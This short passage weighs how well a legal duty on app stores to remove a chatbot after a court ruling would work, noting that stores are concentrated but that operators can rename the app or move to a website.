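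A duty on app stores to remove a chatbot after a court ruling would be fairly easy to enforce, because a few large companies run most of the stores. It would affect small foreign apps that have little else to lose in the United States. But the operator could return under another name or move to a website, which app stores don't control.
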